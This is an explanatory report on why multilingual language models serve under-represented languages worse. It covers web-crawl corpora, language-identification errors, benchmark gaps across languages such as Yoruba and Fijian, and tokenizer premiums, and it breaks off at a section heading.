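# Language bias and unequal representation quality in multilingual language models

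## How a multilingual model is built and what under-representation means

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A multilingual model does this in many languages with one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies offer such models to speakers of a hundred languages or more, but the models work best in English and a handful of other languages that are common on the web. Most of the rest are under-represented, meaning their share of the training text is small, either in absolute terms or relative to the number of people who speak them. Some are also low-resource, meaning little usable digital text exists in them.

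One short sentence can show how a model is built. In English it is "We ate the fish that was caught in the morning." In Fijian, which has about 350,000 speakers, it is "Keitou sa kania na ika ka siwa e na mataka." *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, uses a faulty version of the Fijian sentence, with *kana*, "to eat", where the grammar requires *kania*, "to eat something".

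### From web pages to a training corpus

Multilingual models are trained mostly on web text. Many open training corpora start from snapshots of the web made by Common Crawl, a non-profit whose software follows links and stores the pages it finds. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) took almost 100 of these snapshots from 2013 to 2024, removed pages on a blocklist of adult sites and extracted the running text from the page code. A classifier then assigned each document a language. Next, they removed near-duplicates and filtered out documents in which, for example, words repeated too often or too few lines ended in punctuation. About 40% of the documents were English, and the rest yielded a corpus of 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages.

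Filters that work well for English can damage the data for other languages. Thai and Chinese, for example, don't put spaces between words, so a program needs a special tool to count them. Most earlier multilingual corpora were nevertheless filtered by much the same rules for every language. Penedo and colleagues set their thresholds from each language's statistics, and checked the choices by training small models on different versions of the data in nine languages, which did not include Fijian. Such experiments need test questions to score the models, and many languages have few or none.

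### How much text each language has

Burkert and colleagues compared each language's number of speakers with its share of the pages in a Common Crawl snapshot from early 2026. The last column below shows each language's page share divided by its number of speakers, scaled so that English equals 1.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
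| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 1 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 1.6 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 4.2 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 3.8 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Czech and Indonesian have almost the same share, though Indonesian has twenty times as many speakers. Fijian has by far the smallest share in the table, yet it has perhaps twice as many pages per speaker as Tagalog, the main language of the Philippines.

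The English share depends on what one counts. W3Techs (2026) finds English on 49.7% of websites. But many sites exist in several languages, and OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* puts the average at 1.6 language versions per site, so counting versions instead of sites would give a different figure. For training, the number of tokens matters most. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a piece of a word. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens in four open corpora with the same tokenizer. English made up 55% of their own corpus, 35% of its predecessor, 38% of Google's MADLAD-400, and 78% of FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined. All four draw on web crawls, so the English share of a corpus depends heavily on the choices its builders make.

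Developers of many leading models do not publish the mix of languages in their training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates it by having each model generate 100,000 sequences and identifying their languages. The output leaned strongly towards English. This method assumes that the languages a model generates reflect those in its training data, which outsiders cannot check without the data. *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an English share of 92% for ChatGPT.

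Internet access explains only part of the mismatch between text and speakers. Arabic speakers make up an estimated 5.2% of the world's internet users, according to International Telecommunication Union figures in *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), eight times Arabic's share of crawled pages. People online often write in a language other than the one they speak at home. Burkert and colleagues give the example of the Philippine web, which is largely in English. Wealth also matters, and the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) notes that languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce on the web even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The crawl adds its own bias because it starts from a list of known addresses. Common Crawl has been collecting non-English starting points since October 2024 and has added over 4,700 with the help of volunteers. A large number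 of articles doesn't necessarily mean many writers, since bots have swollen the Swedish and Cebuano editions of Wikipedia, according to Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia*.

### Wrong labels and noisy text

The measured share of pages in each language depends on software that guesses a page's language and is least accurate for small languages. Most of these identifiers compare short runs of characters in the text with those typical of each language they cover. Common Crawl uses CLD2, which can identify 160 languages. Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. If an identifier has no label for a language, the pipeline either drops the text or files it under another language.

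In HPLT 3.0, the language identifier had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so it labeled most of that text as Bosnian. Fluent speakers who inspected samples judged 66–75% of the Bosnian documents and 19–31% of the Asturian documents to be in the wrong language, compared with at most 1% for English, German and Japanese. The Asturian corpus often contained Spanish.

The problem is worse for rarer languages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell et al., 2026) tested eight language identifiers. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, had an average false-positive rate of 0.006% across 1,351 languages. This means that for every 100,000 lines not in a given language, it mistakenly assigned six to that language. Fijian makes up about one page in a million, so at that error rate a Fijian corpus would collect about sixty pages in other languages for each page in Fijian.

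Language identifiers also do worse on real web text than on the text developers usually test them on. GlotLID had an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on web lines labelled by native speakers. F1 falls both when the identifier gives wrong labels and when it misses text it should have found. The two test sets cover different languages, so web noise may not account for the whole drop. GlotLID's mistakes included labelling a list of football clubs as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and an Uzbek page of birthday messages as Hausa.

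Stricter sorting leaves less text. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) combined several identifiers and got more precise labels, but lost much of their coverage of low-resource languages. Discarding text can still improve a model. Penedo and colleagues got their best Swahili model after discarding almost 65% of the pages that their classifier had labelled as Swahili.

The text that survives is often narrow or repetitive. Bible sites supply more than half the documents in up to 25 of the HPLT 3.0 corpora, a pattern strongest in African languages. If Fijian data follows this pattern, most of a model's training examples of *ika* ("fish") may come from the Gospels. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that 17.3% of the supposedly cleaned Somali text in the previous HPLT release consisted of exact duplicates. An older audit, *Quality at a Glance* (2021), covered 205 single-language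 corpora and found at least 15 with no usable text.

### From text to prediction

The tokenizer cuts the finished corpus into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 250,000 entries in Google's Gemma models. Most tokenizers build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample, merges them into a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent strings therefore become single tokens. The English word "morning" is very likely to be a single token, while the Fijian word for it, *mataka*, is more likely to be split into two or three, because few Fijian words are frequent enough in the sample to get an entry.

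Script also matters because the standard encoding stores an English letter in one byte, an Arabic letter in two and a Chinese character in three (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*). A language's token premium is how many times more tokens it needs than English for the same content.

For each token, the model looks up a starting vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector and mixes in information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "caught" comes to reflect that the sentence is about fish. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden representation.

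After the last layer, the model compares the vector of the latest token with a stored vector for every entry in the vocabulary. A closer match gives a higher score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. Xu and colleagues write the measure of error, the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

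where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Suppose that the model has processed the English sentence as far as "in the" and gives "morning" a probability of 0.2. That token adds 1.6 to the loss. If the model gives *mataka* a probability of only 0.002 at the same point in the Fijian sentence, the loss grows by 6.2. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a batch of text.

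Because the loss is a sum, the languages with the most text dominate it. If each language's share of tokens matched its share of pages, English would contribute about 400,000 terms for every Fijian one. But Fijian can also benefit from text in other languages, because all languages use the same parameters and training on one can improve another. Researchers call this effect cross-lingual transfer.

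### Under-represented in the data, the vectors or the results

A language can be under-represented in a multilingual model's data, vectors or results. Under-representation in the data can be measured by counting how much text there is in the language. In the vectors, it means that the model encodes the language's text less distinctly or less richly than it encodes English. In the results, it means that the model makes more mistakes in the language. When Burkert and colleagues tested five models on the faulty Fijian sentence, three accepted it as correct.

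Data scarcity does not fully determine how well a model handles a language. Across the languages of *M-GATE*, translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Developers can also put extra effort into a language. Korean has a smaller share of the crawl than Czech, but every major laboratory trains and tests specifically for it. Shani and colleagues argue from a survey of the literature that gaps between languages often shrink once researchers equalise how they split, encode and sample the text. On that view, much of the inequality comes from design choices rather than from some languages being intrinsically harder.

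"Less distinct" vectors can mean two things. A language's vectors may be hard to tell from those of other languages, such as Fijian from English, or the vectors for different words within a language, such as *ika* ("fish") and *mataka* ("morning"), may lie close together. Either can be true without the other, as an example with two-number vectors shows. If *ika* is (10, 1), *mataka* is (10, −1), and every English word has a negative first number, the sign of that number separates the languages perfectly, but the two Fijian words point in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 0.98. If instead *ika* and "fish" are both (1, 0), and *mataka* and "morning" are both (0, 1), the Fijian words are easy to tell apart, but nothing in their vectors identifies them as Fijian. This isn't necessarily a defect,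 since shared vectors may be what allows learning to pass between languages.

The two claims also need different tests. To see how well a model separates languages, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the language from the hidden representations. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, tested how well models separate words by computing the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens from the same language. Similarity was higher in lower-resource languages, which means their tokens were more crowded together. Because both tokens in each pair come from the same language, this measure cannot show whether a model confuses that language with another.

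### Parallel text and resource tiers

Researchers compare languages using parallel text, which has the same content in each language. If the English sample were news and the Fijian sample scripture, a difference in the vectors might reflect the subject rather than the language. The usual source is FLORES, a set of translated sentences from wiki articles. The development set of its current version, FLORES+, has 997 sentences in 222 language varieties. Meyer and Buys passed FLORES sentences through nine open models and recorded the vectors at every layer. FLORES text is formal and mostly translated, so results on it may not carry over to everyday writing.

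Researchers also need a way to rank languages by the amount of text they have. Many sort them into resource tiers. Meyer and Buys did not have the training data of the models they studied, so they used the size of each language's section of MADLAD-400 as a stand-in:

| Tier | Characters in MADLAD-400 | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | over 200 billion | English, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch |
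| High | over 5 billion | Estonian, Turkish, Swedish, Finnish, Danish, Norwegian, Lithuanian, Latvian |
| Medium | 500 million to 5 billion | Afrikaans, Kiswahili, Kinyarwanda, Hausa, Amharic |
| Low | 100 to 500 million | isiXhosa, chiShona, isiZulu, Igbo, Yorùbá, Sesotho |
| Very low | under 100 million | Oromo, Luganda, Ewe, Twi, Lingala, Wolof |

These tiers measure the absolute amount of text and ignore the number of speakers. Tier names also mean different things in different studies. Kinyarwanda is a medium-resource language here but falls into the lowest of the three tiers that Burkert and colleagues use, which are also based on digital and institutional support. All the languages in the lower three tiers are African, and none in the upper two are, so a difference between high and low tiers could be partly due to grammar or word structure as well as the amount of text.

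## How far performance falls in under-represented languages

On translated multiple-choice exams, the strongest models of late 2026 score almost as well in Yoruba as in English. The gap is wider in weaker models and in tasks that require writing in the language. Nobody has measured the gap for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

### Exam scores of current models

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists results by language for its current Claude models on Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU. MMLU is a large set of four-option questions on school, university and professional subjects. Each number below is a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the strongest of the four models and Haiku 5.5 the weakest.

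| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| German | 97.4 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Chinese | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Arabic | 96.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 96.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 94.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 87.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

Spanish and Yoruba are 1.3 points apart in Fable 5.2 and 11.1 points apart in Haiku 5.5, so switching to the cheaper model reduces performance more in Yoruba than in Spanish. The difference might also seem larger to a user than these percentages suggest. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and achieves 87% of that score in Yoruba, it gets about 22 questions in 100 wrong in Yoruba, compared with 10 in English.

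Averages over many languages show even less about performance in any one language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU across 42 languages. A 20-point drop in one of those languages would lower that average by about half a point. The same model averaged 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

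Independent results are similar to the laboratories' own for widely spoken languages. Artificial Analysis runs *Global-MMLU-Lite*, a shorter version of the exam, in 16 languages, including Burmese and Yoruba. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gemini 4 has since replaced, averaged 93.2%, with 95% in English and 94% in both Chinese and Hindi. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same scores in English and Chinese but 92% in Hindi.

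### What the exams can miss

MMLU contains many questions about American law, history and government, and translation doesn't change their subject matter. A model can answer them in Yoruba using facts it learned from English text, which may make the gap look smaller than it is for a user who asks about Nigerian law. Translation errors make the gap look larger, because a mistranslated key term may cause the model to get a question wrong that it could otherwise answer.

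IrokoBench reduces translation errors by using human translators. It covers 17 African languages and has three parts: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, solving school maths problems, and answering MMLU questions. The MMLU questions still have their American content.

INCLUDE avoids both problems by using exam questions first written in the local language. *Beyond translation*, from EPFL, the Swiss university that led the project, gives the example of a user who asks in Greek about local traffic rules and gets an answer in fluent Greek based on British law. A translated exam would probably not reveal this failure. But locally written exams have different questions in every language, so if a model scores lower in Greek than in Hindi, the Greek exam may simply be harder.

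Low scores are easy to misread because guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option exam. The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model, scored 80.3% on school science questions in English. On translated versions, it scored 27.3% in Yoruba, 26.9% in Northern Sotho and 26.1% in Hausa. The Yoruba score is about a third of the English score, but only 4% of it once the 25 points expected from guessing are subtracted from both. The scores in these three African languages are too close to rank them. In Amharic the model scored 6.1%, far below chance, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer.

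These exams also require almost no writing, because the model only has to pick an option. Anthropic had the models think at maximum effort before answering, so a model could translate the question into English and solve it in English. High scores therefore show that a model can read Yoruba well enough to answer exam questions, but not that it can write good Yoruba.

### Reading, writing and grammar

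Writing in an under-represented language does seem to be harder for models than understanding it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared models from before the current generation, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, on seven tasks. Every model did better in English than on average across the African languages. Gemini 2.0's results for naming a text's topic in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic were close to those in English. Translating from English or French into African languages was notably harder for the models, which the report attributes to the need to produce the language as well as understand it. Recognising a topic is also unusually easy, since a few familiar words may be enough.

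AfroBench tests African languages more widely, with 15 tasks across 64 languages. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) links the performance gap it found to uneven language data and digital representation.

Even reading comprehension is less reliable when models must answer from a text without options to choose from. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested how well five models understood evidence in different languages, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one. The models scored lower in Portuguese than in English, and all five did worse still in the 16 other languages. On a second set of texts, tested with three of the models, the overall gap was 0.136. The languages ranked similarly in both sets, with a correlation of 0.76, though with so few languages the true value could be anywhere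 from 0.38 to 0.92.

Grammar tests can measure performance in languages that have no exam. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports scores for 101 languages. In such tests, the model usually has to pick the correct sentence from two nearly identical ones, so guessing earns 50%. All but one of the models scored above 90% in Hindi, but scores ranged from 55% to 86% in Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language of eastern Germany.

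The same results include Eastern Armenian, the standard form used in Armenia, and Western Armenian, the standard form spoken mainly in the diaspora. The model that did worst in Eastern Armenian fell from 83.5% there to 69.1% in Western Armenian. The model that did best fell only from 99.4% to 97.8%. As with the Claude models, the weaker model lost more in the less common language.

Most of the evidence on the Indigenous languages of the Americas comes from dedicated translation systems. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) measured quality with chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its short strings of characters and words match those in a human translation. Adding artificial training text raised scores by 4.0 points in Aymara, 2.0 in Guarani and 0.7 in Quechua, but quality in Aymara remained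 low. These figures do not show how well a general-purpose model handles the three languages.

### Does English always come first?

In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) used 12 languages to test the assumption, common among researchers, that models work best in English. They wrote 40 short scenarios such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", each followed by a yes-or-no question, in this case whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists who were native speakers adapted the scenarios from English. Three models and 40 native speakers of each language answered every question three times, using one word. The table gives the estimated accuracy, in per cent, for eight of the languages.

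| Language | Humans | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Arabic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has far less text online. DeepSeek-V3 did no better than chance in Japanese. Humans were more accurate in Japanese than in any other language, so the questions were clear enough for people. Random slips also probably don't explain the models' errors, since Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 were mostly at least as consistent as humans when they answered the same question again.

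The study's explanations are less certain than its scores. Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy was higher in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish, but they chose Spanish as the reference point because the models had done so well in it, which makes such a pattern more likely. They also found that accuracy rose more steeply with the number of speakers among languages in non-Latin scripts, and concluded that these languages need more training data. But the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text, as Czech and Indonesian show. The analysis covered thousands of answers but only 12 languages, which is few for separating the effects of script, number of speakers and similarity to Spanish.

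*The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared English with 13 other languages on knowledge questions that do not depend on any one culture. Every model's estimated ability was higher when the questions were in English than when they were in any of the other languages. The average gap was 0.79 on the study's ability scale, compared with 0.44 for Chinese and 0.37 for French.

The two results are compatible. Moskvina and colleagues tested whether a model can work out who did what to whom, and the answer was always in the sentence. A knowledge question also requires the model to retrieve a fact that may have appeared mainly in English in its training data. The exact rankings are not a reliable guide to current models, because newer models have replaced all three tested and the one-word limit left little room to work through the problem in the answer.

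### Measuring how even a model is

A low score in Yoruba can mean that a particular model neglects the language, or that the test is hard and all models do badly on it. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to separate the two. It first estimates the score that one could expect on a given task in a given language with current technology, using the combined results of many models. This is the performance potential. The performance realisation ratio is a model's actual score divided by that potential:

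$$R_{m,\ell} = \frac{s_{m,\ell}}{p_{\ell}}$$

Here $s_{m,\ell}$ is the score of model $m$ in language $\ell$, and $p_{\ell}$ is the potential of that language on the task. A ratio above 1 means the model does better than expected. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a model's ratios across all languages divided by their mean, measures how unevenly the model performs relative to expectations. It is zero if the ratio is the same in every language.

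An invented example with two models shows the calculation.

| Language | Potential | Model A: score | Model A: ratio | Model B: score | Model B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 88 | 1.10 | 76 | 0.95 |
| Swahili | 60 | 66 | 1.10 | 57 | 0.95 |
| Yoruba | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 38 | 0.95 |

Model A's coefficient of variation is about 4.4%, and Model B's is zero. By this measure Model B is fairer, even though Model A performs better in all three languages. Across 13 model variants and 11 datasets, the paper likewise found that higher overall performance did not necessarily come with greater fairness across languages.

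A Yoruba speaker would still be better off with Model A. The coefficient doesn't measure how good a model is, so it makes sense only alongside the scores. It also doesn't capture failures that all models share. Model B scores twice as high in English as in Yoruba and still counts as perfectly even, because the other models do badly in Yoruba too. The paper's third measure, language potential, describes the languages instead of the models, so a low value for Yoruba would show that models in general do poorly in that language.

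### The change since 2024

The gap on translated exams has narrowed greatly since 2024, most of all in the languages where it was widest. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives figures for older models, again as percentages of each model's English score. From Haiku 3.5, released in 2024, to Haiku 5.5, the figure rose from 46.1 to 87.0 in Yoruba, from 64.7 to 94.0 in Swahili and from 72.9 to 95.4 in Bengali. Spanish, which had little room to improve, rose from 94.6 to 98.1. Opus 4, a much larger model from 2025, reached only 78.9 in Yoruba.

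Part of this narrowing may come from the tests themselves. The older figures come from a different translation of MMLU, made by professional translators for OpenAI. English scores are also close to the maximum, so they have little room to rise while other languages catch up. A harder exam could show a gap that no longer appears on MMLU. MMLU has also been public for years, so some of its questions may have been in the models' training data.

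Not every new model has been an improvement. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on MMLU in 13 languages in 2025. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the version with extended thinking scored marginally higher than the earlier o3 in Swahili, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi but slightly lower in Arabic and four European languages. The version without extended thinking scored slightly lower than o3 in all 13.

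No comparable series of writing scores covers 2024 to late 2026. In Burkert and colleagues' 2026 results, translation quality still closely tracked a language's share of the web, which suggests that a considerable gap remains.

### Languages without a reliable test

Fijian is not among the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, so the trend in Yoruba and Swahili may not hold for it. *MultiWikiQA* (2025) covers 306 languages by using a language model to write questions about Wikipedia articles, with answers that appear word for word in the text. The performance of the six models tested on it varied greatly between languages. But people checked the fluency of the questions in only 30 languages. In the others, some of the errors may come from faulty questions, especially where the model that wrote them is weak in the language. The method also needs a Wikipedia edition, which most languages lack.

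Another approach is to combine existing tests. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) tracks models in up to 200 languages on translation, maths and general knowledge, and updates the results automatically. According to Slator's *German Gov-Backed AI Benchmark Tracks Large Language Models in 200 Languages*, the monitor started with ten examples for each combination of model, task and language. If a model can answer 70% of all the questions, its score on a random ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. Ten examples are therefore enough to reveal a complete failure, but too few to track gradual progress in a single language.

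Developers' lists of supported languages don show how well a model performs in each language, which takes testing. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues in *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* that developers' language counts have not translated into reliable performance in local communities, and gives as one example Meta's claim that its speech recognition covers 1,600 languages. Languages without a test tend to have the least text, so an average over the tested languages probably overstates how well models serve the rest.

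## How tokenizers and text encoding treat languages unequally

Software converts text into bytes and then into tokens before a model learns anything, and this conversion already treats languages unequally. With one current tokenizer, news text takes 14 times as many tokens in Khmer as in English, and most providers charge by the token. It is much less certain whether such differences also make a model's answers worse.

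### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

A toy example shows why byte-pair encoding favours frequent languages. Suppose the text sample contains the English words "the" five times, "then" twice and "that" twice, and the Fijian words *na* ("the") three times and *ika* ("fish") once. Each letter is one byte here, so the algorithm starts from single letters. It then merges the most frequent pair at each step.

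| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 9 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 7 | the |
| 3 | n + a | 3 | na |

If the vocabulary has room for only three new entries, the process ends here. The word *the* is now a single token, but *ika* still takes three because each of its pairs occurs only once. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. It splits *then* into *the* and *n*, but leaves *mataka* ("morning") as six tokens.

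Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 entries, but languages compete for them in the same way. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) measured the effect by training tokenizers with 50,000 entries on French and English parliamentary debates. With no French in the training sample, French text needed 1.82 times as many tokens as its English equivalent. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the French share from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. A modest share of the sample therefore gave French most of the benefit, at least with only two languages competing.

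### Scripts that need more bytes

Byte-pair encoding starts from bytes, and some scripts use more bytes per character than others. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the syllable *ki* consists of a consonant and a vowel sign, each of which takes three bytes. The algorithm therefore starts with six bytes, compared with two for *ki* in Latin letters, and needs more merges to reach a single token. If the vocabulary reaches its size limit first, a token may contain only a fragment of a character.

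Bytes per character can mislead, since one Chinese character takes three bytes but often carries as much meaning as several English letters. Researchers therefore compare whole texts using a language's byte premium, which is the number of bytes it needs to express the same content as an English text, divided by the number of bytes in the English text. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives byte premiums of 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan, another language of Myanmar. A gigabyte of Burmese holds about as much content as 285 megabytes of English. Byte-normalised sampling corrects for this by allotting such languages more bytes of training text.

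### Token premiums in current tokenizers

The token premium compares the number of tokens instead:

$$P_T(\ell) = \frac{N_T(\ell)}{N_T(\text{English})}$$

Here $N_T(\ell)$ is the number of tokens that tokenizer $T$ produces for a text in language $\ell$, and the English text has the same content. Serval, who is developing a competing tokenizer for French, measured premiums on professionally translated news:

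| Language | OpenAI o200k | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

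The Khmer text has the same number of bytes in every column, so the spread in its premium from 2.43 to 14.32 comes from the tokenizers. A premium of 14 suggests that Tekken has very few Khmer entries and encodes much of the text almost byte by byte. Hindi has a lower premium than French in Gemma 3, so a non-Latin script does not always lead to a high premium.

Wolof has far less text online than Hindi, yet its premium never exceeds 1.8. One likely reason is that it uses the Latin script and can reuse pieces that the tokenizer learned from other languages. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found a similar effect with a tokenizer built for Portuguese, which needed about 24% fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua than the best of six widely used tokenizers but could not properly encode non-Latin scripts.

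Newer tokenizers have reduced most premiums, though unevenly. Câmara measured premiums on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that Tamil's fell from 9.6 with OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer to 2.3 with its 2024 tokenizer, while Amharic's fell only from 10.0 to 6.8.

Some published premiums count tokens per word, which can change the ranking of languages. With OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer, *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports 1.85 for Yoruba and 2.26 for Zulu, while Câmara reports 3.14 for Yoruba and 1.62 for Zulu. Zulu words carry a lot of content, so they take many tokens even when the whole text does not. The texts also differed, which may explain part of the disagreement. Arnett and colleagues avoid using words as a unit, citing a single Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus".

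A tokenizer with a low premium can still produce a high token count. The tokenizer that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 share has a French premium of 1.45, lower than Llama 3's. But it splits all text into smaller pieces, and Serval counted 122,000 tokens for the French news text, compared with 71,000 in Tekken. Prices per token are therefore hard to compare between providers.

### What a token premium of 3 means in practice

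The table compares a report of 100,000 tokens in English with its translation into a language with a token premium of 3. It assumes a price of $2 per million tokens, a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens, and Somide's figure of 1.22 tokens per English word.

| | English | Token premium of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the report | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Price of reading it | $0.20 | $0.60 |
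| Content that fits in the context window | 105,000 words | equivalent of 35,000 English words |
| Time to write an answer | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Content in 3 billion training tokens | equivalent of 3 billion English tokens | equivalent of 1 billion English tokens |

A translation that uses three times as many tokens as the English original can cost more than three times as much to process. According to Serval, Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 per million on longer ones. At those rates, a 100,000-token English report costs $0.20, and a 300,000-token translation costs $1.20, six times as much.

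The last row assumes that the developer gives both languages the same number of training tokens. An under-represented language may not have that much text. If the developer uses all the available text, the premium doesn't change how much content the model is trained on, but that content takes three times as many tokens to encode.

More tokens also require more computation. The attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, compares tokens with one another, so a text three times as long requires about nine times as many comparisons. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Token Tax* to calculate that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training. That probably overstates the increase, because much of the computation outside attention grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

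### Premiums remain when every language gets the same data

Giving each language an equal share of the tokenizer's sample would not make the premiums equal. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 monolingual tokenizers across 97 languages, matching them in algorithm and vocabulary size and giving each 300 megabytes of text. They then counted the tokens each needed for the same FLORES sentences. The counts still varied widely between languages, even though no language shared a vocabulary with another.

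Arnett and colleagues then tested three possible remedies, starting with better-matched training text. Tokenizers produced fewer tokens when their training text resembled the FLORES sentences, and this similarity explained 24% of the variation in token counts, more than any other factor. But when they retrained tokenizers on parallel text for seven languages with especially high counts, the counts fell by only about 1%.

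Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language worked much better. A larger vocabulary reduced token counts in all languages but left the differences between them about as large as before. Arnett and colleagues therefore plotted token count against vocabulary size for each language and found the size that would give a common target count. Tokenizers of these sizes had about 85% less variance in their token counts than tokenizers of a single size.

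The third remedy was to allow merges across spaces. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before merging, so a token can't be longer than a word. The Fijian sentence about the fish has ten words, so it needs at least ten tokens, however large the vocabulary. If merges can cross spaces, *e na* ("in the") can become a single token. Allowing these merges lowered both the average token count and the differences between languages at every vocabulary size tested.

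Neither of the two successful changes removed the differences completely. Token counts still depended on bytes per character and on how long a text is in each language. Applying the results to a multilingual tokenizer would mean reserving more vocabulary entries for some languages than for others, which the experiment did not test.

### Choosing merges for the worst-off language

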